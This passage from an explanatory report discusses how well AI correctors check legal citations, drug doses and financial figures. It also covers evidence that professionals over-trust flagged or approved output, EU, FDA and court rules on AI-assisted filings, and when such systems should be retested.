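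Many models accepted a page because it discussed the right topic. Verma therefore added instructions to look for the quoted words and to check that the page itself supported the statement. The table shows the effect on citations from court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, before → after | Correct citations flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% → 73% | 13% → 20% |
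| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% |

Verma concludes that the instructions made models more likely to flag any citation, rather than better at picking out the wrong ones. That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well, but Claude Opus 4.6 caught many more errors with hardly any extra false flags.

Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 citations have the wrong page. With the new instructions, Claude would catch about 26 of them and flag 48 correct citations, while GPT-5.4 would catch 37 and flag 185 correct ones. The better choice depends on how long a lawyer takes to check a flag. Small differences in these rates mean little, because three legal analysts agreed with Verma's assumed labels only 84% to 88% of the time. Stronger models have also been released since both studies.

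Neither study tests whether a case is still good law, and Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener has no information on this. Commercial services record later decisions that criticise or overrule a case, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the criticism affects the point in question. A citation checker also cannot reveal a controlling case that the brief never mentions. *From Process to Evidence* cites a New York judge who saw such omissions as a major problem in AI-generated filings, some of which ignored binding decisions from the state's own appeal courts.

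A reasonable policy is to let the corrector propose fixes to citation details when a full database confirms the fix. When it is unclear whether the cited authority supports the claim, the corrector should flag the citation and show the page, and a lawyer should decide whether the authority still holds.

### Checking medical and financial statements

To check a dose, a corrector must match the drug, unit, route and frequency along with the number, and it must distinguish an amount per dose from an amount per day. It needs the patient's record as well as the drug label, because advice against starting metformin, for instance, doesn't apply to someone who already takes it.

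*VERGE* (2026) extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from clinical notes, and the main error it caught was an accurately quoted passage attached to the wrong finding. A test that only confirms that each quotation exists would have missed these errors. One clinician supplied all the labels, so the error counts are uncertain, but the same error is clearly possible in any system that cites its evidence.

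Guidelines also change, as the cardiology audit's mismatched editions showed. A corrector that has two editions of a guideline should show the doctor both dates instead of silently choosing one. Software can safely check whether a dose is outside the labelled range, but when advice depends on the patient, it should only flag a problem or propose a change.

Financial figures are often easier to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had AI reviewers check short briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Software could mark every final brief against the companies' quarterly filings, since all the figures extracted for 30 sampled companies appeared on the printed statements.

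However, matching digits is not enough. For example, a filing might list revenue, in thousands of dollars, as 412,000 for the three months to June and 805,000 for the six months. A corrector that searches only for "805" would accept $805 million as second-quarter revenue, which was actually $412 million. One that ignores the unit could change a correct $412 million to $412,000. The library should store each figure with its company, line, period and unit, as well as the filing date, since companies sometimes restate old results.

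If all of these match, a silent correction in finance is easier to defend than almost any edit in medicine or law. Explanations of why revenue fell, however, need a person's judgement. The Bloomberg study also showed that an accurate statement can still break the firm's conduct rules.

*Counting the Bandages* also compares the time spent checking with the time lost to errors, counting each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check of a brief takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The AI reviewer did more lookups when the stated error rate rose, but it didn't follow this rule. A firm that wants every line checked above a certain risk should build the rule into the software rather than leave it to the model.

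### Do people check less when text looks verified?

People interpret signs of confidence differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so they "wouldn't need to do that". In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators only slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy answers seemed, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The participants were members of the public giving opinions, so the results don't show how carefully a professional would check an answer.

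Verification features can also raise trust just by being there. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), design professionals trusted an AI tool more partly because it offered ways to check its output. *Verified, not generated* (2026) argues that a label naming the expert who checked a text can instead prompt readers to scrutinise it. Both effects could occur, so behaviour is worth measuring directly.

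In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice with 30 pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared photographs of dispensed pills with reference images, 100 times alone and 100 times with AI advice. Half of them saw only ticks or crosses showing whether the pill's features matched, and the others also saw how certain the AI was. In each block of 100, 24 bottles held the wrong drug.

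| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | Ticks only | Ticks with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The 76.7% is weak evidence of false assurance, because each pharmacist saw only two wrong drugs that the AI approved, which makes 30 decisions in each group. The pharmacists with ticks got 23 right, and those who also saw the AI's certainty got 25. Lester and colleagues call the certainty display a safeguard against bad advice, but that claim rests on a difference of two decisions. The harm from false alarms is much better supported, with 240 decisions in each group.

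Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked eye movements in what appears to be the same trial. Pharmacists directed 19% to 26% of their looks at the AI's advice, but looked at the dispensed pills no less often. However, they only had to compare two pictures, which takes seconds, and a doctor who must open a guideline to check a sentence has more to gain from trusting a tick.

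Other experiments found larger effects of wrong advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate errors for the other. The second group had significantly lower diagnostic scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists, who first saw ten correct suggestions to build their trust. Very experienced radiologists were 82% accurate when a later suggestion was right and 46% accurate when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

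Neither comparison includes people working alone, so neither shows whether they would have done better without the AI. None of these experiments gave professionals text that a corrector had marked as verified. Their results make false assurance a serious possibility, but the size of the effect in a particular hospital or law firm is unknown.

A simple calculation shows what the hospital needs to measure. Let d be the share of errors that the corrector flags, as before. Let a be the share of flagged errors that the reader then catches, b the share the reader catches among errors the corrector approved, and u the share the reader catches when working alone. With the corrector,

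share of errors caught = d·a + (1 − d)·b

This exceeds u only if

d > (u − b)/(a − b)

For the pharmacists who saw only ticks, the required recall is (0.812 − 0.767)/(0.918 − 0.767), or about 30%. The AI rejected 22 of the 24 wrong drugs, so the pharmacists caught about 91% of them overall, compared with 81% without the AI. If false approval had lowered b to 50%, the required recall would have been 75%. A detector that finds 40% of errors would help when the required recall is 30% but do harm when it is 75%.

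The hospital can estimate b by placing known errors in practice documents that carry the corrector's mark and counting how many its staff catch. It should repeat the exercise after some months, because a good record may lead staff to check less. The mark should describe what the corrector did, such as "doses compared with the 2026 label", since "verified" suggests it checked everything.

### People also miss errors without a corrector

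Unaided review also misses errors, which is a fair argument for correctors. The pharmacists missed nearly a fifth of the wrong drugs when they worked without AI. *One note in three* (2026) cites a software vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. The vendor has an interest in that result, and some of the extra flags may be wrong, but Cecil and Freedman's experts also missed errors that they recognised on a second look.

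*For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are harder to spot.

A fair test compares a professional using the corrector with the same professional working without it for the same amount of time. Equal time matters because a corrector may not save any time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the content of AI drafts, yet their reviews took as long as before because they remained responsible for every line.

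Reading only the flagged passages may save time, but staff should also keep reading some unflagged text, chosen at random and weighted towards the most serious risks. The reasoning comes from a different task, payments in the US food-aid programme, for which *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, reviewing only its flags brought 17 jurisdictions to their target error rate, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 25. When it flagged all the errors it was able to detect, the numbers were 21 and 27, because there were still some kinds of error it could not detect.

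### Duties in force in late 2026

The EU has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for systems listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That list includes credit assessment. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products, which the National Law Review notes can include medical devices.

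Whether a corrector falls under these rules depends on its intended use. One inside a credit-scoring product may well be covered, while one that checks a bank's press releases probably isn't. Under the Act's article on human oversight, people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, so evidence on false assurance will have legal as well as practical value.

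In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which medical software counts as a regulated device. The guidance is non-binding, but it interprets a binding law. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information such as patient records and guidelines.
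- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The last condition affects which action a corrector may take. A flag or proposal that shows its source, with the date or version of the guideline, fits the condition fairly well. A silent rewrite fits badly because the doctor can't see that there is anything to review. The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its output. Software that gives recommendations to patients, which would include the metformin chatbot, meets the definition of a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for every such product.

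US courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for its citations. On 28 May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules so that anyone who signs a filing certifies that all its legal authorities exist and are accurately cited, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). The rule took effect on 15 June, and the Appellate Practice Section of The Florida Bar lists penalties that include contempt, dismissal of the case and payment of costs. A federal magistrate judge has asked for a similar national rule, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* (2026).

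Other courts' orders vary. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) describes some that require disclosure of AI use, some that ban it and some that only urge caution, as well as fines of up to nearly $60,000. Judges can also act without new rules. In 2025, bankruptcy judges put an existing federal certification rule to new use by sanctioning lawyers for fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI* (2025).

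A lawyer can't meet this duty by saying that a corrector approved the text. The duty may also extend to the other side's filings. Verma describes a California case in which the court refused to award sanctions to opposing lawyers who had failed to alert it to fabricated citations.

### When to test again

The most obvious reason to retest is a change to the model that writes, checks or revises the text. As with Llama Guard, newer versions aren't reliably better. In Verma's test on court opinions, GPT-5 caught 56% of wrong pages and the later GPT-5.4, without extended reasoning, caught 49%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. A supplier should therefore have to announce model changes in advance.

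When a new edition of a source comes out, the hospital or firm should also update the affected labels, then rerun the cases that depend on them. New editions can appear within weeks, as when the FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 replaced a version issued on 6 January.

Moving a legal corrector to another jurisdiction changes both the law and the data available for checking its output. Liu and colleagues contrast the patchy free databases in the US with Canada's CanLII, which has generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. Treating a "not found" result as a strong warning might be sensible for recent Canadian cases but produce many false alarms for American ones. A drug corrector faces the same issue with national drug labels when it is used in another country.

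Document format matters even within one profession and country. All 14 of Verma's model configurations caught a larger share of wrong pages in briefs than in court opinions, by 12 to 26 percentage points. Verma suggests this is because briefs make narrower statements, but didn't test it. A bank's detection rate will probably also change if it moves from short summaries to full reports, or from text to tables.

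After any of these changes, a quick check can catch gross failures. *The Checking Problem* (2026) recommends running the same input three times and confirming that the cited passages exist, which takes almost no effort. The full test should follow, and any threshold should be recalibrated. Until the corrector passes, it should only flag text, and any "verified" mark should show the date, model and source edition it refers to.
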